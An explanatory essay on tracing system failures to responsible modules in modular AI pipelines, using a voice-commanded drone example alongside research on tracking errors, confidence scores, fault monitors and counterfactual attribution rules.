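# Tracing failures to the responsible module in modular AI systems

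## What does it mean to say that one module caused a failure?

A modular AI system consists of separate parts, each with its own task. A self-driving car might have one part that detects pedestrians, another that predicts where they will walk, and another that plans the car's path. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026), a paper on testing such systems, calls this design standard even in safety-critical fields such as driving and medical diagnosis. Such a system can have many parts. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) cites a count of 18 machine-learning models in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system.

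Designers split a system into modules so that separate teams can develop and test the parts independently and reuse them in other products. The split is also meant to help with diagnosis. When the whole system does something wrong, people should be able to find the part that went wrong and leave the rest alone. It isn't obvious that they can, and the answer depends on what "went wrong" means for a part.

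### A drone and a red sedan

*Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) describes a phone app that would let one operator command several drones by voice. Suppose the operator selects a drone and says "follow the red sedan".

A language parser takes the words, the map, and the drone's latest position and battery report and produces a structured command. It also extracts the phrase "the red sedan". A visual grounder matches that phrase to an object in a frame of the drone's video. Its detector draws a box around the car that fits the phrase, and its tracker keeps the box on that car from frame to frame. The grounder then uses the box and the camera's position to compute where the car is on the ground. Finally, a placement planner uses that location to compute where the drone should fly to stay a fixed distance from the car. If the operator has selected several drones, the planner gives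 each one its own spot so that they don't collide.

Each of these parts is a module, meaning that it has its own task and a defined input and output. A boundary is the point where one module passes its output to the next. A misfire is a wrong output from a module, whether or not the drone then does anything wrong. A system failure is the drone as a whole doing the wrong thing, such as following a blue van. Attribution means identifying the module or modules that caused a system failure.

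How finely to divide a system into modules is partly a matter of choice. Krishnan and Ting treat the detector and the tracker as one layer, the grounder, so "the grounder failed" is a complete answer in their scheme. An engineer repairing the system would want to know whether the detector or the tracker was at fault.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems go wrong, has more exact terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

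In the drone, for example, the developers might have trained the tracker on too few scenes in which one vehicle passes in front of another. The resulting weakness is a fault, and it stays dormant until a blue van overtakes the sedan. The box then slides onto the van, so the tracker's stored position for its target is wrong, which is an error. When the tracker passes the van's box to the planner, it has failed at its own boundary, and this failure is the misfire. The drone as a whole has not failed yet, because nothing has gone wrong outside it, but it will have failed if the planner sends it after the van.

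The term for the wrong box depends on where one draws the system boundary. It is a failure of the tracker, an error inside the drone, and an external fault for the planner. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as a chain, in which each component's failure becomes the next one's fault. People can argue for a long time about "the fault" in such a system if they have different boundaries in mind.

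Errors often don't lead to failures, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the system may have redundancy, either intentional or accidental. The other is that the system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it first. If the box jumps to the van for three frames and then returns to the sedan, the drone barely moves, because three frames last only a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. If the parser drops the word "red" but only one sedan is in view, the grounder still picks the right car. Both are misfires that cause no system failure, so a record of misfires will usually be longer than a record of failures, and finding a misfire in the record doesn't show that it caused a failure.

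A system can also fail while meeting its specification. The drone might follow the right car at exactly the specified distance, and the driver might notice it and panic. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a fault in the specification, and they accept that people may recognize it as a failure only afterwards. They call failures "subjective and disputable" for this reason. A system can also fail when every module does its specified job but two of them make incompatible assumptions.

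The taxonomy defines a fault as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, so identifying one is a judgment that a person makes from evidence and could get wrong. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults, so more than one module may have caused a failure.

### The separability claim

Krishnan and Ting argue for modules by comparing them with a fused model, a single network that goes directly from sensor data and instructions to actions. If such a network sends the drone after the wrong car, they say, an operator cannot tell from its output whether the error was in the language, the vision or the placement. They write that "a fused model entangles failure modes", while separable layers "let each failure surface at its own boundary". They also expect separate layers to fail loudly instead of silently.

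Running the modules one after another adds time, and Krishnan and Ting acknowledge that it can also cause cascading errors, in which one module's wrong output makes later modules go wrong. To guard against this, they have the operator approve each module's output before the next module uses it. They say the modules are worth the overhead only if the operator can tell which one failed.

The paper does not test whether operators can pick out the right layer. It is, by its own description, "a proposal, not an evaluation", and it reports no measurements from a working system. Its five closing open questions include the total delay in the field and resistance to deliberate deception, but not whether operators would pick out the right layer. The claim is therefore a design argument. It is reasonable, but it treats three separate questions as one: whether the modules are distinct in the design,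 whether their misfires leave distinct traces, and whether a person can read those traces correctly.

### Distinct modules

The drone's modules are clearly distinct on paper because Krishnan and Ting list the inputs and outputs of each. The grounder, for example, must output a record with the drone's identifier, a box, a class label, a confidence score, a track number and a location on the ground. But a record with a box around the blue van meets these requirements even if that is the wrong vehicle, because the list specifies only the form of the output.

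Kästner and colleagues use a program that computes taxes to show why assigning blame requires a specification. One module calculates adjusted income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income module is to blame, since the deductions module correctly processed the number it received. This judgment is possible because a specification defines which outputs are correct for any input. Learned modules have no such specification. Developers use machine learning largely because they cannot write one, and they expect some share of wrong outputs even from a good model.

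The drone falls somewhere in between. Its planner is ordinary optimization code with explicit rules, such as a default minimum horizontal distance of 8 meters between drones, so an engineer can check its output against those rules. Most people would also agree on which car is the red sedan, though a maroon hatchback might cause some disagreement. The parser is harder to judge because operators use ambiguous phrases like "the other one".

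Modules' responsibilities can also overlap. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects in the image, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences from the list without access to the image, and a reranker compares the sentences with the image and picks one. The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a score of only 0.57, the language model had produced an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite its low-scoring word. The paper concludes that nobody could separate the three contributions.

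They also found that repairing a module can make the system's output worse. In another photograph, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. With a corrected list, the system produced a caption about a person who wasn't there, apparently because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely. So a module can make an error that doesn't cause the system's failure.

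### Distinct traces

Even with clean modules, a failure may first appear in a module that didn't cause it. Suppose the parser again drops the word "red", but this time a white sedan and a red one are both in view. The parser passes on "the sedan", and the grounder draws a box around the white one, which fits the phrase it received. The phrase shows that the grounder wasn't at fault, but anyone who sees only the box around the wrong car will blame the grounder, and so will a later investigator if nobody stored the phrase.

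Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that blaming the first module seen to fail "may be misleading", because an earlier module may have made a subtle error that no check caught. Checks on modules in the middle of a chain are almost inevitably incomplete, because it is hard to define the one correct output for each input.

The hardest misfires to attribute are silent ones, where the output is wrong but looks valid, so no error is reported. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and use "silent failure" for cases where no output arrives at all.) Krishnan and Ting expect their grounder to fail loudly, and it would when it finds no matching car or loses the one it was following. Those misfires are easy to attribute. But a high-confidence box on the wrong car would raise no alarm, and the only safeguard left would be the operator looking at it.

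### Readable traces, and who reads them

People must also be able to understand a trace. The diagnostic method of Nushi and colleagues requires that modules have clearly defined inputs and outputs and, as a separate condition, that people can interpret them. A box on a video frame is easy to interpret, but interpreting a list of 500 sentences with likelihood scores takes patience.

A useful explanation of a failure therefore depends on who will read it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that sets separate levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. The finished standard keeps this approach. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent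 and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident.

The drone's operator works from a phone screen and has only a few seconds to act. A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 14 meters every second, so a drone that has locked onto the wrong car is soon in the wrong place. In Krishnan and Ting's design, the operator can make every drone under AI control hover with a single tap, without knowing which module failed. Attribution then helps the operator choose a remedy. The operator should rephrase the command if the parser failed, or tap the right car if the grounder picked the wrong one. Rephrasing a command that the parser had already handled correctly wastes time while the sedan drives away.

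An investigator has a different job from the operator and far more time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. An investigator can compare the parser's phrase with the grounder's box, ask the manufacturer for more data, and test one explanation against another. But an investigator usually arrives after the event and depends on what the system stored, whereas the operator could look at the live video. A design might serve one of them well and the other badly, so the claim that "people can tell which module misfired" is too vague to test without specifying whether it refers to operators or investigators.

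### Cause and blame

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, or an important factor in it. Legal responsibility includes having to pay compensation or face punishment, and moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. On this account, a causal contribution is generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. The law, however, may hold someone liable for an outcome to which they contributed nothing.

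Attributing a failure to a module is a claim about cause, not blame. For accident investigations, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) directs the NTSB to determine "one or more probable causes" of an accident and to recommend ways of preventing another. A later paragraph of the same rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, states that the purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Krishnan and Ting similarly leave it to policy whether a finding about which layer misfired should lead to legal accountability.

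People will be tempted to go straight from identifying a cause to assigning blame, and the operator has the most to lose. Ryan and colleagues describe how a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs they did not create and may not have understood. This could happen with the drone design. If the grounder boxes the white sedan and the operator taps Accept, the log will contain a wrong box and a human approval of it. Both are causes of what follows. How much blame the operator deserves depends on facts that a log of module outputs may not include, such as how many other drones needed attention at that moment and whether anyone had explained what the box meant.

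## What can a module show the operator at its boundary?

An operator can tell which module failed only if each module produces something at its boundary that a person can check. Krishnan and Ting build their drone design around this requirement. Every layer must have a typed output (a record with fixed fields), an inspection artifact (a version of that output the operator can view on the phone), and an override for when the artifact looks wrong.

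### The three artifacts

The language parser must return a sequence of drone commands, a short question for the operator, or a refusal with a reason from a fixed list, such as "selection empty". The app restricts the language model to text that fits the command format, so it can't produce malformed commands. The app then checks that every destination is inside the operating area and outside any no-fly zone, that altitudes are within a set range (30 to 120 meters by default), and that the operator has selected every drone in the command. If a check fails, the app asks the operator a question that quotes the failing field. Otherwise, a preview panel lists each command with a one-line explanation, such as "Drone 2: fly to waypoint W", and the operator confirms, edits or rejects it.

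Krishnan and Ting write of the parser that "silent failure is not in the contract", but this holds only for commands that break a rule. None of the checks compares the command with what the operator meant, so if "red" is lost from "follow the red sedan", the remaining command is still valid.

The grounder's artifact is a candidate box on a paused video frame, with a label and a confidence score. The operator can accept the box, tap a different one if the detector proposed several, or reject them all. After a rejection, the drone sends a single high-resolution image to the phone, where a larger model repeats the search. Once the operator accepts a box, the tracker takes over, and the detector runs again only if the tracker loses the car or the operator requests it. During tracking, the grounder issues an updated record for every frame. If the tracker loses the car, the grounder issues a final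 record with one of three reasons (occluded, left frame, low confidence), the drone hovers, and the phone notifies the operator.

The planner shows the operator a map with each drone's assigned position in its own color and a dashed line from the drone's current position. The operator can confirm the plan, reject it, or drag one drone to a new spot and let the planner rearrange the others. If the drones can't fit in the area at a safe distance from each other, the planner produces no plan and displays the reason. If planning takes longer than a second, it instead places the drones at random offsets around a single point and displays a warning.

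### Gates, ribbon and log

The operator must approve each artifact before the next layer runs, and no commands go out in the meantime. Minor actions don't need this approval. A single drone can hover or make a short move after a one-second pause in which the operator can cancel. Takeoffs, landings, flights of several drones and anything involving a tracked person always need explicit approval. Krishnan and Ting chose this strict sequence to keep each command "unambiguously attributable to the layer that produced it".

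A status ribbon at the top of the screen shows the name of the layer that made the most recent proposal. It is red while the proposal awaits approval and green afterwards. If something goes wrong in flight, the operator can tap the ribbon to jump to the stored artifact of what Krishnan and Ting call "the responsible layer". The ribbon also has a "something is wrong" option, which makes the drones hover, saves the current state of the pipeline, and returns the operator to the start for a new command. This rollback discards everything, including the parsed command. Krishnan and Ting considered letting the operator undo only the grounder's work, but the layers would then have to share state, which they think would break the separation between layers.

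The artifacts also go into the audit log, which an investigator would read after an incident. For each command, the log holds the operator's words, the parser's full prompt and response, the accepted box, and the planner's table of positions. The phone keeps the log for 30 days by default.

### Five ways to follow the wrong car, or lose the right one

Suppose the operator selects two drones and says "follow the red sedan". The table gives five misfires and what each artifact would show.

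| Misfire | Command preview | Accepted box | Map | Can the operator read the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parser drops the word "red" | "Follow the sedan" | A white sedan | Drones around the white sedan | Yes, by comparing the preview with the spoken words. The box alone suggests the grounder. |
| The grounder boxes a maroon hatchback and the operator accepts it | Correct | The hatchback | Drones around the hatchback | Yes. The phrase is right and the box is wrong. |
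| The tracker loses the sedan behind a truck | Correct | Correct | Correct, then the drones hover | Yes. The final record comes from the grounder and gives a reason. |
| The tracker slides onto a similar red car | Correct | Correct | Correct when approved | No. All three artifacts are right and there is no error record. |
| The planner puts one drone too far from the car | Correct | Correct | One drone out of place | Usually, but a wrong location from the grounder can look similar. |

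An operator with only one drone may have no map to check. In Krishnan and Ting's example of this command, the drone starts following as soon as the operator accepts the box.

The operator can easily trace the dropped word to the parser only if they read the preview carefully. Suppose they don't, and a box appears around the white sedan. If they reject it, the larger model on the phone gets the same incomplete phrase and might well pick the white car again. If the detector had boxed both sedans, the operator could tap the red one. That would correct the selection, but nobody would learn that the parser had caused the error.

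Placement errors are similarly ambiguous. The planner relies on the grounder's estimate of the car's position. If the drone's compass heading is slightly off, that estimate will be wrong, and the planner will arrange the drones correctly around the wrong point. The operator would see drones in odd places on the map and could reasonably blame the planner.

### The slide onto a similar car

The fourth case is a silent misfire. When the box moves to the other car, the grounder's record still arrives on time for every frame with every required field, and its contents are plausible because the box does contain a red car. None of the three reasons for ending a track applies, since the tracker is following a fully visible car and may have high confidence.

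This is a known weakness of the kind of tracker that Krishnan and Ting chose, which derives from the SAM 2 model. Such trackers keep a memory of how the target looked in earlier frames. When several outlines in a new frame could be the target, the tracker commonly keeps the one with the highest confidence. If it stores a wrong outline, it then uses that outline to look for the target in later frames. *SENTRY* (2026) identifies this reliance on confidence alone as a key source of drift when objects move, block one another or look alike. It proposes checking that an outline is consistent with the earlier ones before storing it.

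Better memory doesn't eliminate the problem. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) presents another tracker based on SAM 2, built to avoid confusing its target with look-alikes. In one test video it followed a white rabbit for almost half the sequence, then lost it against an avalanche in the background. The paper describes such scenes as highly challenging even for human observers, so an operator watching a small phone screen might not notice the failure.

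An operator watching closely might notice the box change cars, because the drone sends the current box and a low-rate video preview back to the phone. If they then tapped "something is wrong", the saved state could show the box on one car while the earlier artifact showed it on another, which would point to the tracker. This works only if the saved state includes the video frame, and Krishnan and Ting don't specify whether it does. If nobody taps, the log holds the accepted box, which is correct, but Krishnan and Ting don't list the later boxes among its contents.

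Another design has a language model check the mission periodically instead of relying on the operator to notice problems. In *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the model compares the estimated positions of drones and targets with a stored command, such as "Follow the red car", and corrects any mismatch. This could catch a drone that has wandered off, but if the tracker has switched cars, the estimates would still show the drone where it should be relative to its target. The system can also reassign a target partly by choosing the nearest one, which is risky when the nearest one is a look-alike.

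### What the ribbon identifies

The ribbon's more basic problem is that it shows the layer that made the latest proposal, even if that layer did nothing wrong. When the parser drops "red" and the grounder draws its box around the white sedan, the ribbon shows the grounder. When the tracker switches to another car, the latest proposal is probably the planner's map, which the operator approved before takeoff. The ribbon is then green, and tapping it opens a correct plan.

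Krishnan and Ting write that the tap leads to the responsible layer's artifact, but they give no procedure for identifying that layer. It is much easier to tell which layer produced a command than which layer caused it to be wrong. While the drone is following a car, every flight command comes from the planner, whatever the original mistake was.

The longest example, a search for a lost hiker, doesn't test this part of the design. The parser interprets the request correctly, and the first box the operator sees marks the right person. The only malfunction is a drone losing radio contact, which the communication software detects without using any of the three AI layers.

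Displaying all three artifacts side by side, along with the current box, would be more useful. The operator could then start with their own words and look for the first step that doesn't match. This would work for four of the five cases in the table without any automatic diagnosis and make the slide easier to spot.

The approval gates also make the operator a possible cause of failure. The operator can accept a wrong box, or cause the error directly by dragging a drone to a bad position. In the hiker example, the operator moves one drone 40 meters, and the ribbon attributes the edit to the planner's layer. An accepted box is also ambiguous. It might be the detector's only proposal or the operator's pick from several, and the log as described keeps only the accepted box. Minor commands go ahead after one second, so approval might mean only that nobody was looking. An investigator would need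 the log to show whether the operator tapped to approve the command or it went ahead automatically.

### What the gates cost

Krishnan and Ting acknowledge two drawbacks, delay and cascading errors, but give numbers only for delay. They expect a command to several drones to take two to four seconds when the language model runs on the phone and three to six when it runs in the cloud. These estimates are not field measurements and exclude the time people take to decide. In the hiker example, 11 seconds pass between the detection and the start of tracking, mostly while the operator enlarges the image to check that the orange patch is a jacket and not a tarp. The hiker was lying still, but a car at 50 kilometers an hour would have traveled about 150 meters in that time. Krishnan and Ting don't explain how the tracker would find a target that had moved so far since the paused frame.

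*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much such delays matter. It introduces DroneCATS, a benchmark in which one AI model makes all of a drone's decisions. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most successful model in simulation, took a median of 3.5 seconds per step. In real indoor flights, it succeeded in all five attempts to approach a visible, stationary target but in none of the five with a visible moving target, even though those targets moved at only 0.15 meters per second. A much smaller model that needed 0.6 seconds per step succeeded in three of the five flights with moving targets. Five flights per condition is very few, but the simulations also favored faster models on moving targets. Krishnan and Ting's drone would be less affected once it is following something, because its tracker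 runs on board for every frame, but the delay before tracking starts is still a danger.

Pausing to check can still help. In one DroneCATS episode, a model was flying toward the wrong car. It used an optional "think" step to compare the view with its instructions, recorded a mismatch, and flew to the right one. But the drone hovers while the model thinks, and when the researchers removed the option, success on moving targets rose from 29.1% to 37.8% across the ten models. They caution that they also changed the prompt, which may explain part of the gain.

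The gates are also the main defense against cascading errors, but they protect only the start of the mission. After the operator accepts a box, the planner updates the drone's course at the tracker's frame rate, and nobody could approve 30 updates a second. So there are no gates during the part of the flight when the tracker can switch to another car.

### Scoring grounding and tracking separately

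Researchers can measure grounding and tracking separately if they know the right answers. *TrackWAM* (Gong, Ying et al., 2026) studies robots that follow a person through a simulated environment. A grounding model uses a description to draw a box around the person in the first frame, and a tracking system then follows whoever is in the box. The researchers tested grounding alone on 1,405 opening frames for each of three tasks. A box counted as correct if it was on the right person and overlapped enough with that person's true bounding box. They also counted how often a model boxed the wrong person and how often it produced no valid box.

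In scenes with other people nearby, Grounding DINO, an earlier version of the detector Krishnan and Ting chose, was correct in 78.3% of frames. It boxed the wrong person in 8.5% of frames (about 119) and gave no valid box in 0.14% (about 2). Most of its remaining errors were boxes that fit the right person poorly. The best model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was correct in 96.4% of frames, but it chose the wrong person 43 times and gave no box about 4 times. Of these two errors, only a missing box alerts the operator, so most of the serious grounding errors in these crowded scenes were silent. The proportions could differ for cars seen from the air.

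To test the second step, Gong and colleagues started the tracker with a correct box from the simulator, so the grounder could not have caused any later failure. Their own system succeeded in 92.2% of episodes with one person and 84.3% with distractors. A simpler combination of a tracker and a separate controller did far worse, with success rates of 38.7% with one person and 10.7% with distractors on the researchers' new benchmark. That benchmark let them control how similar the other pedestrians looked. Similar-looking pedestrians evidently cause failures even when the first box is correct.

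Gong and colleagues also found 43 episodes in which the grounding model's first box failed the test but the robot succeeded when given a correct box. They report that a tracker using only video cannot correct itself after starting on the wrong person. When the target carried a radio tag that gave the robot a distance and direction, the robot recovered in 28 of the 29 cases where the box contained the wrong person, but it could not start in the nine cases with no valid box. The tag helped because it provided information about the target that didn't depend on the camera.

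Failures that come later are harder to attribute. In 1,405 single-person episodes, the robot failed 110 times, and in 66 of those the person got too far away. In half of the 66, the robot had barely moved over the last ten steps despite commands to go forward. In one example, it stalled at a narrow opening while the person was still in view. An operator who knew only that the robot had lost its target might blame the tracker for a movement problem.

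DroneCATS has a similar limitation. It records separately whether the drone reached the target and whether the model declared that it had arrived. This is informative, because one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B, came close enough to the target in 63.1% of runs but succeeded in only 21.2%, mostly because it didn't announce its arrival. Park and colleagues sort the unsuccessful runs into six types:

- The model declared arrival, but never while close enough with the target in view.
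- The drone reached the target and the model never declared arrival.
- The target was rarely in front of the drone, which they call "never grounded".
- The drone went back and forth or in circles.
- The drone faced the target but didn't get much closer.
- The run ended for some other reason, usually lack of time.

These terms describe behavior. "Never grounded" means that the target was within 45 degrees of straight ahead in fewer than 10% of steps. This could happen because the model failed to recognize the target or because it searched in the wrong direction. Since one model makes every decision, there is no module boundary at which to check which of these happened. Both benchmarks also depend on a simulator that provides the target's position at every moment, which an operator in the field does not have.

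### Modules that report their own faults

A system can check for signs of trouble while it runs, even when it has no correct answer to compare its output with. Orf, Ochs and colleagues built a diagnostic system for self-driving shuttle buses in Germany (*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024). German law required a safety driver on board, and the drivers on public routes were not technical experts, so they needed a display they could understand.

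Small diagnostic programs monitor different parts of the bus. Some check whether messages arrive often enough and on time, some compare a value with a threshold, and some test whether a component responds at all. Others use a component's own estimate of how well it is working. Each program reports one of five states: OK, WARNING, ERROR, IGNORE or UNKNOWN. The display combines these reports into eight groups, such as sensors, localization (working out where the bus is) and planning.

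The system also maps which groups depend on which others. If the sensors fail, localization and perception will soon fail too, and a simple display would show three errors. The shuttle's display shows an error for the sensors and turns the other two gray, so the driver can see where the failure started. Krishnan and Ting's ribbon has no comparable feature.

Orf and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately causing faults. When they cut off a sensor, the display briefly showed a localization error before showing the correct group. This happened because a localization check detected the missing data faster than the sensor's own check, which averages over a period of time. A driver who reacted to the first alarm would have blamed the wrong part. When the researchers caused a localization fault instead, the display showed it immediately. They ran six scenarios and did not report how accurate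 the system would be across a larger set of faults.

Most of the checks in those tests looked for missing or late messages. A tracker that has switched to the wrong car still sends its messages on time, so these checks would miss the error. A module could in principle catch more by assessing itself, because it has access to information that external checks don't. But Orf and colleagues warn that a component's report on itself may be overconfident, and that whatever is wrong with the component can distort the report too. For example, a tracker that can't distinguish two red cars can't detect that it has confused them.

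Comparing modules avoids part of this problem. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a graph of tests between modules, such as comparing the obstacles detected by a laser scanner with those detected by a camera. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, and the pattern of disagreements can help identify which. However, in a worked example from an earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), the tests could identify the faulty module only if there was just one fault. Krishnan and Ting's drone has only one camera and one grounder to find the car, so it has no second result to compare.

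### Why confidence scores don't help much

The grounder reports a confidence score, which the operator sees next to the Accept button. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) tested whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the box is right. They tested three detectors, including Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, the two families that Krishnan and Ting propose to use, and found that the scores depend heavily on the size of the object and the wording of the request.

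When the requests all had the same form, Grounding DINO's scores averaged 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones. Both averages understated the detector's real accuracy, but the gap was larger for small objects. The wording of the request had an effect of similar size. For the same box in the same image, the average score fell from 0.40 for a specific request like "a dog" to 0.19 for "an object".

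Their images were everyday photographs, and Krishnan and Ting would use a newer, compact version of the detector, so the numbers won't transfer exactly. But a correctly boxed sedan far below the drone could still get a low score simply because it is small. The wording effect is worse for attribution, because one module's error can change another module's score. If the parser turned "the red sedan" into "the vehicle", the grounder's confidence would probably drop even if it boxed the right car. The operator would then see a low score for the grounder when the parser was at fault.

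Vision-language models, which can write the coordinates of a box as text, have a similar weakness. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs. Given one right box and one wrong box, a model's own probability for the coordinates was higher for the right box 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. When a model boxed the wrong object entirely, the box usually surrounded some other real object, so the mistake would not have been obvious.

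Asking the model again is also unreliable. In a separate test of four models, between 21% and 48% of the wrong answers stayed in roughly the same place across seven altered versions of the image. Cui and colleagues did better by comparing the written box with a rough estimate of its location, extracted from the model's internal state just before it wrote the answer. In an unplanned analysis, they simulated sending the most suspicious fifth of all answers to a reviewer. Their method caught 61% of the boxes on wrong objects, and the other 39% would have gone on to the next module without a warning. Using the model's own probability caught 31%, and picking answers at random caught 20%.

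## By what rule is a failure assigned to a module?

Assigning a failure to one module requires a rule, even with a complete record of every module's output. Several outputs may be wrong, some only because an earlier module passed on a mistake, and some without contributing to the failure. The rules in use require different information and can assign the same failure to different modules.

### The first bad output

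The simplest rule is to check the modules in order and assign the failure to the first one with a bad output. *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a robot arm that stacks blocks, sorts them by color and searches drawers. For each action, a vision-language model writes a short instruction, and a video generator produces several clips of a human hand carrying it out. The vision-language model picks a plausible clip. One module then estimates how far away everything in the clip is (its depth), another tracks the object through the clip in three dimensions, and others turn the object's path into arm movements.

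The researchers saved these intermediate outputs and assigned each failed action to "the first stage whose output cannot be reliably consumed by the next stage". In their example, depth estimation produces a distorted scene and the tracker then produces an unusable path. The path is the more obvious error, but the rule assigns the failure to depth estimation because the tracker had no usable scene.

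This first-bad-output rule takes little work to apply. Someone who can recognize an unusable output reads through an ordered log of the outputs, without rerunning anything. The rule assigns each failed action to one module, so a team can count the failures per module and see where to spend its time. For the robot arm, it assigned most failures to the tracker and depth estimation.

But an output can be usable and still be wrong. When the drone's parser drops the word "red", the phrase "the sedan" is still usable, and so is the grounder's box around a white sedan. The planner can compute a position from that box. Taken literally, the rule identifies no bad output, although the drone is following the wrong car. To catch a silent misfire like this, an investigator would have to compare each output with what the operator wanted, which the rule doesn't mention. Fu and colleagues also give no measure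 of how distorted a scene must be before the tracker can't "reliably" use it.

The tally also depends on what counts as a module's output. Fu and colleagues count the video generator as failing only if none of its clips for an action is feasible, since the next stage discards the infeasible ones. By that standard, it never failed in these trials. On a harder assembly task, 17 of 64 clips were physically feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another, so counting individual clips could make the same generator look like the weakest module.

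Another weakness is that nobody checks whether the first bad output caused the failure, and in driving software it often doesn't. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 simulated drives that had gone well in Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, and added random errors to one module at a time. When they shifted the predicted positions of other road users by up to half a meter, only 17% of the drives failed. An investigator who stops at the first bad output could easily blame a harmless error.

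### Correcting one output and rerunning

The replacement test checks whether a failure depended on one module's error. An investigator corrects that module's output, reruns the failed case, and sees whether the failure disappears. If the drone follows the right car once the phrase reads "the red sedan", the failure depended on the missing word.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formal definition. They study teams of language-model agents that take turns working on a question. One agent might operate a web browser, for example, while another reads local files. Each agent is in effect a module. Their dataset, Who&When, contains records of failed runs from 127 such teams.

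Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before step *t* as it was, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ(*i*, *t*). The mistake is a "decisive error" if the correction turns failure into success:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

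A run can contain several decisive errors, so the definition then selects the earliest one:

(*i*\*, *t*\*) = the pair with the smallest *t* among all pairs for which Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1.

Agent *i*\* is responsible for the failure, and *t*\* is the step at which it made the decisive error.

The rule specifies the earliest module because the replacement test alone would single out too many. Correcting the parser's phrase would have kept the drone off the white sedan, but so would correcting the grounder's box or giving the drone the right flight path. In a simple chain of modules, every module from the original mistake onward meets the test. Choosing the earliest separates the source of the error from the modules that passed it on.

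In other cases the choice is only a convention. If a failure required two unrelated mistakes, correcting either would have prevented it, and the definition assigns the failure to whichever happened first. If either mistake alone was enough to cause the failure, the definition identifies neither as responsible. Suppose the parser drops "red", and the planner also has a bug that will fly the drone too far away to see any car. The mission still fails if only one mistake is corrected, so neither is decisive.

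Which step gets the blame also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting a trivial slip at step 2 also corrects a fatal, unrelated mistake at step 5. The slip then counts as decisive, and it is blamed because it came first. A stricter version would correct only step 2 and let the agents continue on their own, so that they could still make the mistake at step 5.

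Three experts assigned the Who&When labels without reruns, by reading the records and judging which agent was mainly responsible. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts looked for the most severe ones, which may not include the earliest decisive mistake.

### Where the correct output comes from

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does carry out the reruns. Its tool, CanTest, examines robots that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes, such as walking from the kitchen to the living room and then through a green door. The paper divides each robot into four modules, which it calls "capabilities": perception, memory, planning and decision. Its definition is nearly the same as Who&When's, with a capability in place of an agent. After a correction, the robot continues on its own.

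Such a test needs a correct output to substitute, and software testers call the source of correct outputs an oracle. CanTest has one for each capability:

- For perception, a separate image-labeling model supplies the objects that the robot should have seen.
- For memory, the tool compares what the robot recalls with the labels from earlier in its route, and a language model scores the similarity.
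- For planning, an expert program with access to the whole map supplies a near-optimal route.
- For decision, the tool checks whether the robot's next action matches its own plan.

CanTest first flags every output that differs too much from the oracle's. It then replaces the flagged outputs one at a time, rerunning the rest of the journey each time. An error is "failure-inducing" if correcting it leads to success, and CanTest blames the capability that made the earliest such error. In Who&When, only one agent acts at each step, so two decisive errors can't happen at the same time. But all four of a robot's capabilities can act within one step, and the formula doesn't specify which to blame if two make failure-inducing errors at once.

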